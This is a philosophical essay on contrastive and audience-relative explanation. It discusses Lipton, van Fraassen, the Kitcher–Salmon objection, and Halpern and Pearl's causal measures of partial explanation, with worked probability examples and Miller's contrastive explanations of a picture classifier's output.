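Hitchcock argues that if we can explain chance events at all, we can also explain some contrasts between them. He calls it an untenable compromise to accept the first kind of explanation but reject the second. Sober's condition allows only some contrasts to be explained. A coin's bias towards heads explains why it landed heads rather than tails, even if tails was possible. Fairness or a bias towards tails would not explain that result.

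Sober also considers a random draw from an urn in which 20 per cent of the balls are green and the rest are red. If the ball drawn is green, the contents of the urn explain why it is green rather than purple, since there were no purple balls to draw, but not why it is green rather than red. If someone draws 1,000 times, replacing the ball each time, and gets 205 green results and 795 red ones, the contents of the urn explain why each red result was red rather than green, but not why any green result was green rather than red.

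Whether syphilis is enough to explain Smith's paresis depends on the contrast. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so by Sober's test Smith's syphilis does not explain why he got paresis rather than not getting it. It does explain why Smith rather than Jones got it, if Jones had no syphilis and so could not have developed paresis.

Elzein, writing about free will, notes a significant controversy over whether contrastive explanations require determinism. Sober's position seems more plausible than Lewis's for heavily biased processes, because someone surprised that a coin came up heads learns something when told that it nearly always does. For a fair coin, both agree that there is nothing to cite that would explain why it came up heads rather than tails. An explainer should still say so, because the questioner may believe that there was some hidden difference.

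### Shared causes that a listener may still need

Hilton (1991) illustrates premise 3 with the American decision to drop the atom bomb on Japan. The war between the two countries was a necessary condition of that decision. But mentioning the war explains nothing if the questioner is comparing what happened with an alternative in which the two countries were also at war. If the comparison is with a neutral country, the war is the obvious thing to mention.

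A condition present in both cases can still explain the difference between them, so an explainer can't always leave it out. Lipton describes a race at high altitude in which Johnson beat both Christie and Williams. If Johnson does especially well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude can explain why Johnson rather than Christie won. It can't explain why Johnson beat Williams if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. So premise 3 holds only if "shared" means that the cause would also have helped to bring about the foil.

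Lipton thought an advantage of contrastive questions was that the questioner doesn't have to know what the shared conditions are. Someone may ask why a famine happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought. In asking this, she sets aside the drought and every other similarity between India and those countries, even though she could not list them all. A good answer may then be that India failed to build up food reserves. If she asks instead why the famine came this year rather than in earlier years, when India also lacked reserves, she sets aside the lack of reserves and the drought becomes the answer.

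But a listener may need some of that background to see why the difference matters. Suppose we tell someone that Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, and she doesn't know that syphilis can lead to paresis. We have cited the right difference, but Smith and Jones differ in countless other ways, and she has no reason to think this one is more relevant than their hair colour. Similarly, a person who doesn't know that Monash is in Melbourne will learn little from Lewis's answer about the invitation.

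The three premises therefore do not establish the conclusion for every listener. An answer that cites only the difference is enough for someone who knows, or can work out, how that difference led to the fact. Other listeners also need the information that connects the difference to the fact, even though they did not ask for it and it holds equally for the fact and the foil.

Adding superfluous background can also suggest a difference that doesn't exist. Gijsbers thinks answers, like questions, contain contrasts. "He was hungry" can mean that Adam was hungry rather than full or, with the stress on "he", that Adam was hungry and somebody else was not. In a well-known example, someone explains that a sample of salt dissolved in water because a wizard had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under that spell dissolves. Even if every word is true, the answer suggests that ordinary salt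 would not have dissolved.

Gijsbers adds a story in which a sorcerer's apprentice takes hexed salt from the wrong jar, thinking it is silicon dioxide, and is amazed when it dissolves. "Because it is hexed salt" is a good answer for him. The hex is still irrelevant, but he will take the answer to contrast salt with silicon dioxide, and that difference explains why it dissolved. Anyone who adds detail to an explanation has to consider what the listener will contrast it with.

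### Which difference to cite, and how much to say about it

Lipton conceded that there is seldom just one causal difference between a fact and its foil. His rule gives no guidance on which to mention when several differences worked together, or on what to do when some worked against the outcome.

Gijsbers imagines looking out of his third-floor window, seeing his colleague Peter fall past, and wondering why. One answer is that Peter was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier, with nothing to stop him. This might explain why Peter is outside the third floor rather than hovering a little higher up, but Gijsbers wants to know why Peter is there rather than safely inside the building.

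Even with that foil, an explainer has many differences to choose from. Peter jumped from the roof. He was suicidal and had not seen a psychiatrist. He had distrusted doctors ever since they amputated the wrong leg. There are also no benevolent angels, so none caught him. Each of these facts made a difference to whether Peter was inside or falling, and the list could go on indefinitely, especially when it includes things that did not happen. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, discuss the difficulty these absences raise for contrastive explanation.

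The foil also does not determine how much to say about each difference. An explainer could mention Peter's distrust of doctors in a few words, or describe the operation, the complaint he made afterwards and the appointments he later missed. All of these details could help explain why he was not safely inside.

A questioner could narrow the choice by specifying the difference as well as the foil. She could ask, for example, how Peter's attitude to doctors, rather than some other attitude, led to his falling past the window rather than being safely inside. Gijsbers leaves open whether even that question has a complete answer, and he notes that people rarely ask such questions. Someone who has just seen Peter fall does not know which differences she needs to hear about. If she did, she could ask whether he had been suicidal.

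## What the audience does not decide: truth and causal relevance

An explainer who knows the foil still can't tell whether someone who has just seen Peter fall wants to hear about his state of mind, his medical history or how he got onto the roof. Van Fraassen dealt with this by adding a third element to the why-question. In his theory, a question Q is a triple:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the *topic*, the proposition the questioner takes to be true and wants explained. X is the *contrast class*, made up of P and its alternatives. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines the kind of reason the questioner is asking for.

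Suppose someone at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. She may want to know the events that led up to the warping, such as somebody closing a switch. If she already knows those events, she probably wants the standing conditions that allowed them to warp the conductor, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. Or she may think, perhaps wrongly, that the warping has a purpose and want to know what it is. The topic and the contrast class can be the same in all three cases. Her words alone do not settle the contrast class X or the relevance relation R, so we have to work them out from context, including who is asking, who is answering and what they both accept.

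A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it claims that P and A are true and that the other members of X are false. A must also bear the relation R to P and X. For van Fraassen, the word "because" signals only that A is the kind of reason requested. If you ask why he got up at seven and want the events that led to it, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If you want his motive, he will say that he had no real reason, and though he may still mention the clatter, he will not put "because" before it.

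The context also includes a body of accepted theory and information, K. A why-question arises only if K implies that P is true and its alternatives are false, and does not rule out every relevant answer. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen therefore rejects the question of why only one of several men with untreated syphilis got paresis, because accepted medicine rules out any answer.

### Three tests for comparing answers

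Van Fraassen proposed three ways of judging an answer, though he was less confident in them than in the rest of his theory. The first is how probable A is, given K. The second is how far A favours P over the other members of X. Since the questioner already knows that P happened, its probability for her is 1, and no answer could raise it. The second test therefore uses only a part of K that leaves out the knowledge that P happened. He admitted that neither he nor his rivals could say much about how to select that part, and he left it to the context.

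An answer can favour P even while making it less probable. In his illustration, P and nine other outcomes each begin with a 9.9 per cent chance. An answer that lowers P to 9 per cent and the others to almost nothing favours P, because P is now much more probable than any of them.

The third test compares A with other possible answers. Another answer may be more probable, favour P more strongly, or make A irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments with higher rejection rates. "Janet is a woman" then seems to help explain why the university rejected her. But once we know that she applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. The answer that names her department is better, and philosophers say it *screens off* the other.

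Van Fraassen had no formula for combining the tests, and Harding and colleagues think two of them give strange results. The third would always favour the latest link in a causal chain, because each link screens off those before it. Van Fraassen noticed a similar difficulty, and concluded only that an answer which screens off another is better "in some respect". The first test favours causes that were probable to begin with, but experiments suggest that when several causes had to act together, people prefer to cite the less probable ones.

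### The tower and the shadow

The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the length of the shadow does not explain the height of the flagpole. Hempel's model does not account for this asymmetry, because we can deduce either length from the other if we know the angle of the sun. Van Fraassen attributed the asymmetry to the relevance relation. If he was right, a change of context should sometimes reverse it, and he wrote a short story to provide an example.

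The narrator is having tea on an old French chevalier's terrace and complains about the long shadow of a nearby tower. The chevalier says he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because the queen would have been 175 that year. The tower's height and the sun's position then account for the shadow.

That night a housemaid tells the narrator a different story. She says the tower marks the spot where the chevalier killed a maid he had loved madly. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. Van Fraassen holds that if she is right, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

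According to Cani (2016) in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that the chevalier's intention, not the shadow, explains the tower's height. Kitcher seems to be right. If the chevalier had miscalculated and the shadow stopped a yard short of the terrace, his vow would still explain why he built the tower to that height, even though the shadow he wanted never existed. And removing the shadow with floodlights would not change the tower's height. The housemaid's story draws our attention to a different cause of the height, but it doesn't make the shadow a cause. Cani concedes that van Fraassen did not solve the problem as it arose for Hempel, but thinks van Fraassen reinterpreted it and solved the new version.

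### Kitcher and Salmon's objection

Kitcher and Salmon (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, a reprint of their 1987 article, made a more general objection. With the help of a formal version that Kitcher published later, we can set it out as follows:

1. A is relevant to the question ⟨P, X, R⟩ if and only if A bears R to P and X.
2. The theory puts no restriction on R, so a context may supply any relation at all.
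3. Take any two true propositions, A and B, and let the contrast class be B and not-B. There is a relation that A bears to B and this contrast class, and that nothing else bears to anything.
4. If the people concerned accept B, and nothing they accept rules out a relevant answer, then the question with B as its topic and this relation as R arises. Its only direct answer is "because A".
5. So any truth can explain any other.

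If A is "copper conducts electricity" and B is "Victoria is tanned", the relation in premise 3 simply pairs the two. This answer would presumably rank low on van Fraassen's second test, since facts about copper don't make a tan more likely. But the tests only rank answers, so the fact about copper would still count as an answer.

In their other, less artificial example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and wants a reason in terms of the influence of the stars. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets, from which astrological theory implies the date, would then seem to be an explanation. Kitcher and Salmon say we should reject the question because astral influence is not a genuine relevance relation.

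They present van Fraassen with a dilemma. If he adds no restriction, anything can count as an explanation, but if he adds one, he must accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observable phenomena. As an empiricist he could not welcome that, because he held that science aims only at theories that fit what we can observe, and that explanation is one use we make of them.

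### Whether accepted science supplies the limit

Van Fraassen's defenders reject premise 2. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993) credits the philosopher Alan Richardson with noticing that the objectors had misread van Fraassen, who wrote in *The Scientific Image* that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted theories determine which factors are scientifically relevant, and the questioner's interests select only from these. Since astrology is not an accepted theory, van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy just as his critics do.

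Lloyd and Anderson add an example in which people disagree about the science. Only one person in a group of research subjects has developed lung cancer, and Bill asks for an explanation in terms of smoking history. Jane, who accepts a theory on which smoking is relevant, replies that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer. He may reject Bill's question if a scientific theory supports his belief. If he got the belief from a tarot reader, the most he can say is that he doesn't know the answer.

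Cani similarly replies that Kitcher and Salmon misread the role of context by treating it as only a matter of the questioner's interests. In van Fraassen's theory, the context already contains the accepted science, and R has to come from there. Cani sees no difficulty in the awkward consequence that people who accept an astrological theory can count astral influence as relevant.

A community of astrologers could then agree on why Kennedy died that day and all be wrong. Lloyd and Anderson would reply that nobody can check an explanation against anything better than the best theories of the time. Someone who believes in Railton's ideal text can't look it up, so in practice she will accept and reject the same explanations as van Fraassen. This is a fair point about what people can justifiably say at a given time, but later scientists may want to say that an earlier explanation was mistaken,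 not just that people no longer accept it.

The defence also leaves it unclear what makes a factor scientifically relevant. Van Fraassen himself points out that, in atomic physics, a material's atomic structure and its characteristic spectrum each identify the other. Yet citing the structure of a sample of sodium may explain something about it that citing its spectrum could not. Accepted theory includes both facts, so we need some further reason to count only one as relevant.

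Even so, the defence concedes much of what Kitcher and Salmon wanted. Both sides now agree that a questioner's interests can't make just anything relevant, but they still disagree about whether the limit comes from accepted theory or from the world.

### Causal facts limit the choice and the audience makes it

Harding and colleagues treat any "because" answer as a claim about a cause, so causal facts limit what an explainer may cite. The listener's needs, which they model formally as a choice the listener has to make, determine which of the permitted causes the explainer should cite. They point out that a follower of van Fraassen could adopt the same limit by treating relevance as a causal relation. Premise 2 would then be false, because the conductivity of copper did not cause Victoria's tan and no context can make it a cause.

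The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson described how four people might state the cause of a road death. A physician would cite "multiple haemorrhage", a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brake blocks, and a civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning.

Van Fraassen used this example to explain why philosophers disagreed about what marks out "the" cause of an event. One chose the factor we can control most, while another said it was often a factor we can't control. Others proposed the unknown factor or the most variable one. Van Fraassen thought the choice depended on the interests and approach of the person concerned.

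Van Fraassen also thought that, in a sense, nobody could combine the four answers. The planner takes the state of the brakes as given and says that the victim need not have died if the shrubbery had not blocked the view. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and says the same about better brakes. Each varies what the other holds fixed, and van Fraassen says we can't do both at once.

Harding and colleagues have a simpler explanation. All four people cite parts of the same causal model, and their occupations matter because they suggest who their audience is. We imagine the physician writing a report for police who must decide whether to open a criminal case, the barrister addressing a jury, and the carriage-builder talking to the engineers who will design the next model. If the physician had seen the crash and had to testify about whether the driver was distracted, describing the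 victim's injuries would not help.

It seems better to say that the answers can be combined. The planner and the carriage-builder have different interventions in mind, but an inquest can accept both answers if either intervention would have saved the victim. Van Fraassen is right that each speaker has to choose what to hold fixed, but that choice does not determine whether a clear view would have made any difference. If the driver had his eyes shut, the shrubbery was not a cause of the death, even for an audience of planners.

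An answer can also satisfy a listener without giving him a cause. In an example from Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Suppose a listener knows that the pills prevent pregnancy but doesn't know that this man could not have become pregnant anyway. Hearing about the pills makes the outcome less surprising to him. That would be enough on Gärdenfors's account, in which an explanation makes the fact less surprising than it was before the listener learned of it. Harding and colleagues do not count it as an explanation, because the pills did nothing to bring about the outcome.

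The listener may stop asking questions, but he now has a false belief about what the pills did. He needs to hear that the man could not have become pregnant with or without the pills.

Shaheen (2010), in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*, argues that nothing in the meaning of "why" requires a causal answer, or even a scientific one. "To bring oxygen to the tissues" is a good answer to someone who wants to know what the circulation of the blood is for. The questioner therefore helps determine what kind of answer is relevant, but once she has asked for a cause, her interests can't make something a cause if it isn't one.

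### A bad explanation or a good one badly delivered

Suppose the physician tells the planner about the haemorrhage. What she says is true, and the haemorrhage was a cause of the death, but it doesn't help him decide whether to cut back the shrubbery. Philosophers disagree about whether the fault is in the explanation itself or in how she communicated it.

Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that, like the concept of mathematical proof, does not depend on who is asking. Lewis thought that explanation has no special pragmatics (rules for suiting what we say to an audience), so he would count the physician's mistake as an ordinary failure to tell someone what he wants to know. Strevens, whom Harding and colleagues quote, thinks that how scientists communicate is worth understanding only so that we can see past it to the explanatory facts, just as an astronomer studies atmospheric distortion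 to see the stars more clearly.

Achinstein, by contrast, defined explaining partly as an attempt to produce understanding, and Angela Potochnik has urged philosophers to put communication first. Faye (2019), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, holds that explanations are intentional acts of communication, made in answer to particular questions, and that they always reflect some personal or cultural perspective.

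Van Fraassen concluded that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have no explanations in our sense. It would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but no such question would ever arise for it. For Lewis, a being that knew the whole causal history would have the whole explanation, whether or not anyone had asked for it.

Someone can treat communication as part of explanation and still believe in objective causes. Cani cites Achinstein's example of Ernest Rutherford, who explained the scattering of alpha and beta particles by describing the structure of the atom. His explanation succeeded partly because physicists already agreed that they should look for an answer in the microscopic structure of matter. But we can still understand it as a claim about what atoms are really like.

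Both sides would advise the physician to give the planner a different explanation. They disagree about how much she can judge before she knows her audience. If Lewis and Strevens are right, she can establish that her explanation is good and treat how to communicate it as a separate problem. If Achinstein and Potochnik are right, she can establish in advance that her explanation is true and names a real cause, but whether it is good depends partly on who asks.

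The working definition of adequacy is compatible with both views, since on either one the haemorrhage is not an adequate explanation for the planner. But it matters why an explanation fails. If the brakes were sound, blaming them is a mistake whoever the audience is, and presenting the explanation better won't correct it. The physician's account of the haemorrhage needs no correction, and the police may be able to use it as it stands.

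## Measuring a partial explanation against a listener's knowledge

An explainer who has found a true cause still has to judge how much it will tell a particular listener. Gärdenfors measured this by how much the cause would reduce the listener's surprise at the event. We imagine her in a state of mind as close as possible to her present one, except that she doesn't yet know the event happened. A fact explains the event for her if learning it in that state would make her expect the event more.

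Halpern and Pearl set out his account as three conditions. E is the event and A is the fact the explainer cites. Pr stands for the listener's present probabilities and Pr⁻ for her probabilities in the imagined earlier state.

- Pr(E) = 1. She is certain that the event happened.
- 0 < Pr(A) < 1. She doesn't know whether A is true.
- Pr⁻(E | A) > Pr⁻(E). Learning A would have made E more probable.

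The *explanatory power* of A is the size of the increase, Pr⁻(E | A) − Pr⁻(E).

The two questioners in the asbestos case would be surprised by Mr Johansson's lung cancer for different reasons, one because he didn't know where Mr Johansson worked and the other because he didn't know that asbestos is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that each would have put the chance of lung cancer at 1 per cent, and that learning the missing fact would have raised this to 10 per cent. If the explainer gave each questioner the other's answer, neither estimate would change.

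Gärdenfors's conditions do not require A to be a cause of E. A falling barometer has high explanatory power because it makes rain much less surprising, but forcing the needle up would not stop the rain. Halpern and Pearl also report a flaw that Urszula Chajewska and Halpern found. "Victoria is tanned and was born on a Tuesday" has the greatest possible power to explain her tan for anyone who doesn't know her day of birth, because it would raise the probability of the tan to 1.

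### Halpern and Pearl's four conditions

Halpern and Pearl kept the idea that an explanation is relative to what the listener knows, but required the cited fact to be a cause. In the basic version of their definition, as published in 2005, the listener already knows the right causal model, M, and is unsure only about the context u, the values of the factors outside the model. K is the set of contexts she considers possible, and "(M, u) ⊨ E" means E is true in model M and context u. The fact A, which may combine several simpler facts, explains E relative to K if it meets four conditions.

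| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| EX1 | (M, u) ⊨ E for every u in K | The listener accepts that the event happened |
| EX2 | A is a sufficient cause of E in (M, u) for every u in K where (M, u) ⊨ A | Wherever the cited fact is true, it was a cause |
| EX3 | No smaller part of A satisfies EX2 | The answer contains nothing superfluous |
| EX4 | (M, u) ⊨ not-A for some u in K, and (M, u′) ⊨ A for some u′ in K | The listener thinks the cited fact may be true but doesn't know that it is |

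In the technical sense used here, A is roughly a "sufficient cause" of E if A and E are both true and changing A could have prevented E, perhaps with other variables set to particular values. A sufficient cause may need help from other causes, and it may contain irrelevant parts. For example, "The first arsonist dropped a match and sneezed" is a sufficient cause of the forest fire, and EX3 removes the sneeze.

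None of the four conditions requires A to be true. Halpern and Pearl say that we usually expect an explanation to be true and that this requirement would be easy to add.

Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, sets out a revised definition that he adopted in 2016. K may now include situations in which the event did not happen, provided that A and E are both true in at least one. Two conditions, EX1(a) and EX1(b), replace the demand that A be a sufficient cause wherever it is true:

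- EX1(a): wherever A and E are both true, at least some part of A must be part of a cause of E.
- EX1(b): in every situation in K, an intervention that made A true would bring about E.

An explanation no longer has to meet the old EX4, but one that does is "nontrivial". Halpern and Pass (2025) keep this arrangement in *Causality Without Causal Models*.

### The goodness of a partial explanation

Ruth knows only that Victoria is tanned. The reply "She was in the Canaries" does not satisfy EX2 for Ruth, because in one of the five situations she considers possible, Victoria went to the islands but had no sun and got her tan from a salon. Halpern and Pearl call the reply a *partial explanation*, their technical term, and measure how close it comes to meeting their conditions.

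First we remove from K every situation in which A is true but was not a sufficient cause of E. If we call the remaining set K_A, then

goodness of A = Pr(K_A | A).

The goodness of a partial explanation is the probability that the cited fact was a sufficient cause of the event, given that the fact is true. The listener's probabilities already reflect that the event happened. In Halpern and Pearl's example, explaining a tan by citing a trip has goodness 0.9, because a listener who has seen the tan and heard about the trip is 90 per cent sure that it was sunny.

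We can also start from what the listener believed before seeing the tan. Suppose he gave sunshine on the islands a probability s and a visit to a salon a probability t, and treated these as independent of each other and of the trip. If Victoria went, she would come back tanned with probability s + (1 − s)t. The trip was a cause only if it was sunny. So

goodness = s / (s + (1 − s)t).

If he gave sun 0.8 and a salon 0.2, the goodness is 0.8/0.84, or about 0.95. If he gave sun only 0.3, it is 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68. This is well above 0.3 because the tan is evidence of sun. If he kept sun at 0.3 but thought Victoria hardly ever used salons, and so gave a salon only 0.01, the goodness would rise to about 0.98. How likely he thought the trip was does not matter, because goodness assumes that the cited fact is true.

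The same reply fares differently with listeners who know more:

| What the listener knows besides the tan | Goodness of "she was in the Canaries" | What would complete the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but he gave sun 0.8 | 0.95 | That it was sunny |
| Nothing, but he gave sun 0.3 | 0.68 | That it was sunny |
| It was sunny there | 1 | Nothing more |
| It rained there all week | 0 | Nothing, since he can infer that she used a salon |
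| She was there | None, because the reply fails EX4 | That it was sunny |

The revised definition gives the reply two scores. The first is the probability, given the trip and the tan, that the trip was at least part of a cause. This is again 0.95 for the listener who gave sun a probability of 0.8. The second is the probability that sending Victoria to the islands would have produced a tan, which is 0.84 if K includes the situations in which she has no tan.

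All these figures depend on the listener's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it rained all week and Victoria got her tan at a salon. The reply is still true and has goodness 0.95 for a listener who expected sun, but it will leave him nearly certain of a false account. High goodness is therefore not enough to justify a reply when the explainer knows something the listener doesn't.

### Probability and explanatory power

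A good explanation in this sense may still be improbable. The probability of an explanation is Pr(A), the chance that the cited fact is true given that the event happened. Halpern and Pearl also revised Gärdenfors's measure of explanatory power to Pr⁻(K_A | A), the probability that the event will happen with A as a sufficient cause, given that A is true. This measure uses the listener's probabilities from before they knew about the event. On this measure, the barometer has no power to explain the rain, because its fall does not cause rain in any situation.

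To compare the measures, suppose that the listener gave sun 0.8, a salon 0.2 and the trip 0.5 before seeing the tan.

| Answer | Probability | Goodness | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was in the Canaries | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| She was in the Canaries and it was sunny | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| She went to a tanning salon | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the sunshine makes the answer better but slightly less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl call the second answer the only complete explanation. But the third answer, a visit to a salon, also meets all four of their conditions, since it would have been a cause of the tan in every situation where it happened. This answer has perfect goodness even though the listener thinks it is probably false.

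Gärdenfors compares Pr⁻(E | A) with Pr⁻(E). For the first answer, Pr⁻(E | A) is 0.84 instead of 0.80. The extra 0.04 comes from the possibility that Victoria went to the islands, had no sun and used a tanning salon. She would then have taken the trip and got a tan, but the trip would not have caused the tan.

An answer can also have high probability and high goodness but little explanatory power. Suppose someone asking about a forest fire thinks there is a tiny chance that the forest contained no oxygen and that some other gas sustained the fire. "There was oxygen" is then almost certainly true and almost certainly a cause of the fire. But most forests full of oxygen don't burn, so the answer has hardly any explanatory power. Halpern and Pearl make this objection to a common method in artificial intelligence that takes the most probable state of the world as the best explanation.

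More powerful explanations tend to be more detailed, and more detail usually makes an explanation less probable. There is no obvious way to resolve this tension between power and probability. An explainer who knows what happened can ignore part of the problem, since she doesn't have to guess whether her answer is true. It matters more to someone still trying to find out what happened, or to a listener who doubts her.

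### Adding a foil

How we describe the event affects which facts can explain it. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April stops a forest from catching fire during storms in May, but lightning sets it alight in June. The rain helps explain why there was a fire in June, but not why there was a fire at all.

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Tim Miller adapts their definition to questions that state a foil. One of his examples is a program that uses the features in this table to identify arthropods (spiders, insects and their relatives) in pictures. It outputs "unknown" if a picture doesn't match any row.

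| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Miller's answers pair the actual values of some variables with the values that the foil would have needed. The program classified the animal as a bee rather than a fly because the animal had a stinger and four wings, rather than no stinger and two wings. The answer omits the legs and eyes, as Lipton's Difference Condition requires, because they would have been the same for a fly. If we changed both the stinger and the wings, the program would classify the animal as a fly.

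Miller's conditions follow Halpern and Pearl's. The listener must accept that the fact happened and the foil did not. In every situation she considers possible where the cited values hold, those values must make the difference between the fact and the foil. The answer must contain nothing superfluous, and she must not already know it.

By the last condition, someone who knows the whole table needs no explanation of "bee", because she can work out every feature from the program's answer. She may still need one when the answer is "unknown". Suppose the picture shows a spider with only seven legs, and she knows it has eight eyes and no stinger. If she asks why the program output "unknown" rather than "spider", Miller's answer is that the animal has seven legs and a spider needs eight. A plain explanation would mention only the seven legs, so a listener without the table would not learn that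 a spider needs eight.

A listener can also know all the facts but not the rule. Miller extends the program to check the labels people have attached to the pictures. It passes a picture whenever the label is missing or the program's own answer is "unknown". Someone who knows that the picture shows an unlabelled seven-legged spider, but doesn't know this rule, may ask why the check passed rather than failed. She needs to hear the rule, just as the person who knew about Johansson's job needed to hear about asbestos.

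For questions that compare two actual cases, such as why the program recognised one spider and not another, Miller uses a separate set of possible situations for each. The listener may know more about one picture than the other. If somebody changed the program's rules between the two runs, the explanation may have to cite that change.

### Causes the listener already knows

EX4 is the most disputed of Halpern and Pearl's conditions, because people often cite causes that their listeners already know. Harding and colleagues give a counterexample about a late meeting. The condition also creates a problem for the asbestos case that Halpern and Pearl use to introduce their theory.

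When the listener is unsure which causal model is right, Halpern and Pearl's general definition makes an explanation a pair, (ψ, A), where ψ gives causal information and A cites facts. For someone who doesn't know how paresis develops, the explanation of Smith's illness combines an account of how syphilis can lead to paresis with the fact that Smith had syphilis. But EX4 still requires the listener not to know A. On a strict reading, someone who knows that Johansson worked with asbestos cannot receive an explanation that cites Johansson's job, even if it includes the causal connection the listener lacks. Yet in their informal discussion, Halpern and Pearl say that this connection is exactly what the listener needs.

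We could avoid this by treating the connection as a fact. Halpern and Pass note that a background variable can represent uncertainty about the model, with its value determining which equations hold. Explanations can't cite background variables. But if the model itself includes a variable for whether asbestos is dangerous, the explainer can cite its value, which the listener doesn't yet know.

Halpern's revised definition deals with the problem more directly by making EX4 optional. He also gives a case in which an explanation has to include something the listener knows. In his example, the listener wants to know why 4373 is the sum of two squares. By a theorem of Fermat's, an odd prime is the sum of two squares if and only if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The listener knows the theorem and can see that the remainder is 1, but doesn't know that 4373 is prime. Halpern treats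 these mathematical facts as variables, so that the listener can consider it possible that 4373 is not prime. The explanation cites both the remainder and primality, because in some of the situations she considers possible, the remainder is a cause of the result and primality is not.

The revised definition also allows some unhelpful answers. Halpern and Pass describe a listener who knows that Suzy and Billy both threw rocks at a bottle, but not whose rock hit it first. "They both threw" counts as a trivial explanation of why the bottle broke, but the listener would presumably rather hear whose rock hit it. Making EX4 optional seems right, but the explainer must then decide when repeating a known fact will help.

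### Events with no explanation

Under the 2005 conditions, some events have no explanation. Sometimes, as with the fire in the damp forest, this is because the listener can work out the answer. One of Miller's abstract examples resembles the case of a robot that unlocks a door before going through it. Someone who knows that the robot wants to go through, and that it would do so at once if the door were unlocked, can infer that the door was locked, so she doesn't need an explanation of why the robot unlocked the door rather than going through. Someone who doesn't know that the robot has to unlock a locked door first does need one.

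Other events have no full explanation because some of their causes lie outside the model. Halpern and Pearl imagine a television with sound but no picture. The viewer knows that a faulty picture tube can cause this, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for reasons nobody understands. If both faults occurred at once, replacing the tube would not have restored the picture, so the faulty tube doesn't count as a cause in that case. It is therefore only a partial explanation. If the viewer thinks a mysterious fault accompanies a faulty tube one time in ten, the explanation's goodness is 0.9. Adding another fact can't raise this, because the model has no variable for the mysterious fault.

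Halpern and Pearl accept this result, since people do speak of inexplicable events. They also point out that we can make such an event explicable by naming the unknown cause and adding it to the model as a variable. In their view, people do this when they introduce gods to explain mysterious events, and doctors do it when they name a cluster of symptoms and then use the name to explain them.

This is a serious limitation of the measure, because naming the fault would let the viewer give a complete explanation with goodness 1 without teaching him anything more about televisions. A score of 1 means only that the answer covers the possibilities in the model. We can't compare scores from different models unless we also ask whether their variables stand for anything the listener understands.

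### Explainers who misjudge the listener

An explainer usually has to guess what her listener believes. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) examines what happens when she guesses wrong. In the paper's story, Mary and Bob find a hole in the roof of their house. It rains that night, but Bob sleeps in a windowless room and doesn't notice. A third housemate comes home during the rain and knows nothing about the hole. In the morning the floor is wet. Mary tells Bob that it rained, and she tells the other housemate about the hole.

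Shvo and colleagues call an explainer's beliefs adequate with respect to a listener if the statements she thinks would explain the event to him are exactly the ones that would. This is a standard for what the explainer believes about the listener, whereas adequacy for an audience is a standard for the explanation itself. They describe three ways in which Mary could fall short with Bob:

- She forgets that he was there when she found the hole, so she tells him about both the hole and the rain. This is more than he needs.
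- She confuses him with the other housemate and tells him only about the hole. He still can't see why the floor is wet.
- She thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, so she says nothing.

The first mistake wastes a few seconds of Bob's time. The second is worse, but he can ask another question. The third may last longest, because neither of them has any reason to raise the subject.

Shvo and colleagues' definition of an explanation is weaker than Halpern and Pearl's. It requires only that the listener, after accepting the statement, believes that the event happened and has consistent beliefs. If Bob trusts Mary, "the floor is wet" would count as an explanation. But their point about misjudged listeners doesn't depend on this definition. Suppose an explainer thinks her listener gave sunshine in the Canaries a probability of 0.8, when he gave it 0.3. She will think that mentioning the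 trip has goodness 0.95, when for him it has only 0.68.

The explainer could ask the listener what he knows. Shvo and colleagues also mention work by Sreedharan and colleagues on explainers that learn a simple model of the listener, and on explanations that suit several possible listeners at once. For example, Mary could tell both housemates about the rain and the hole. Similarly, "she was in the Canaries and it was sunny" has goodness 1 whether the listener gave sun a probability of 0.8 or 0.3. It tells a listener who knew about the weather something he didn't need to hear, but that seems a minor drawback when the explainer isn't sure what he knows.

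### How good is good enough

Even if the explainer knows the listener's probabilities exactly, the measure gives her only a number. Halpern and Pearl say that people are often satisfied with partial explanations whose goodness is below 1, especially if the explanations are probable, but they do not say how far below 1 is acceptable.

No single threshold would work, because goodness does not measure how fully an explanation answers the listener's question. Suppose Victoria's doctor wants to know whether she has been using tanning salons, and before seeing the tan gave sun a probability of 0.8 and a salon 0.2. After hearing about the trip, the doctor should still think there is a 24 per cent chance that Victoria used a salon (0.2/0.84). Hearing that it was also sunny completes the explanation and brings its goodness to 1, but lowers that chance only to 20 per cent.

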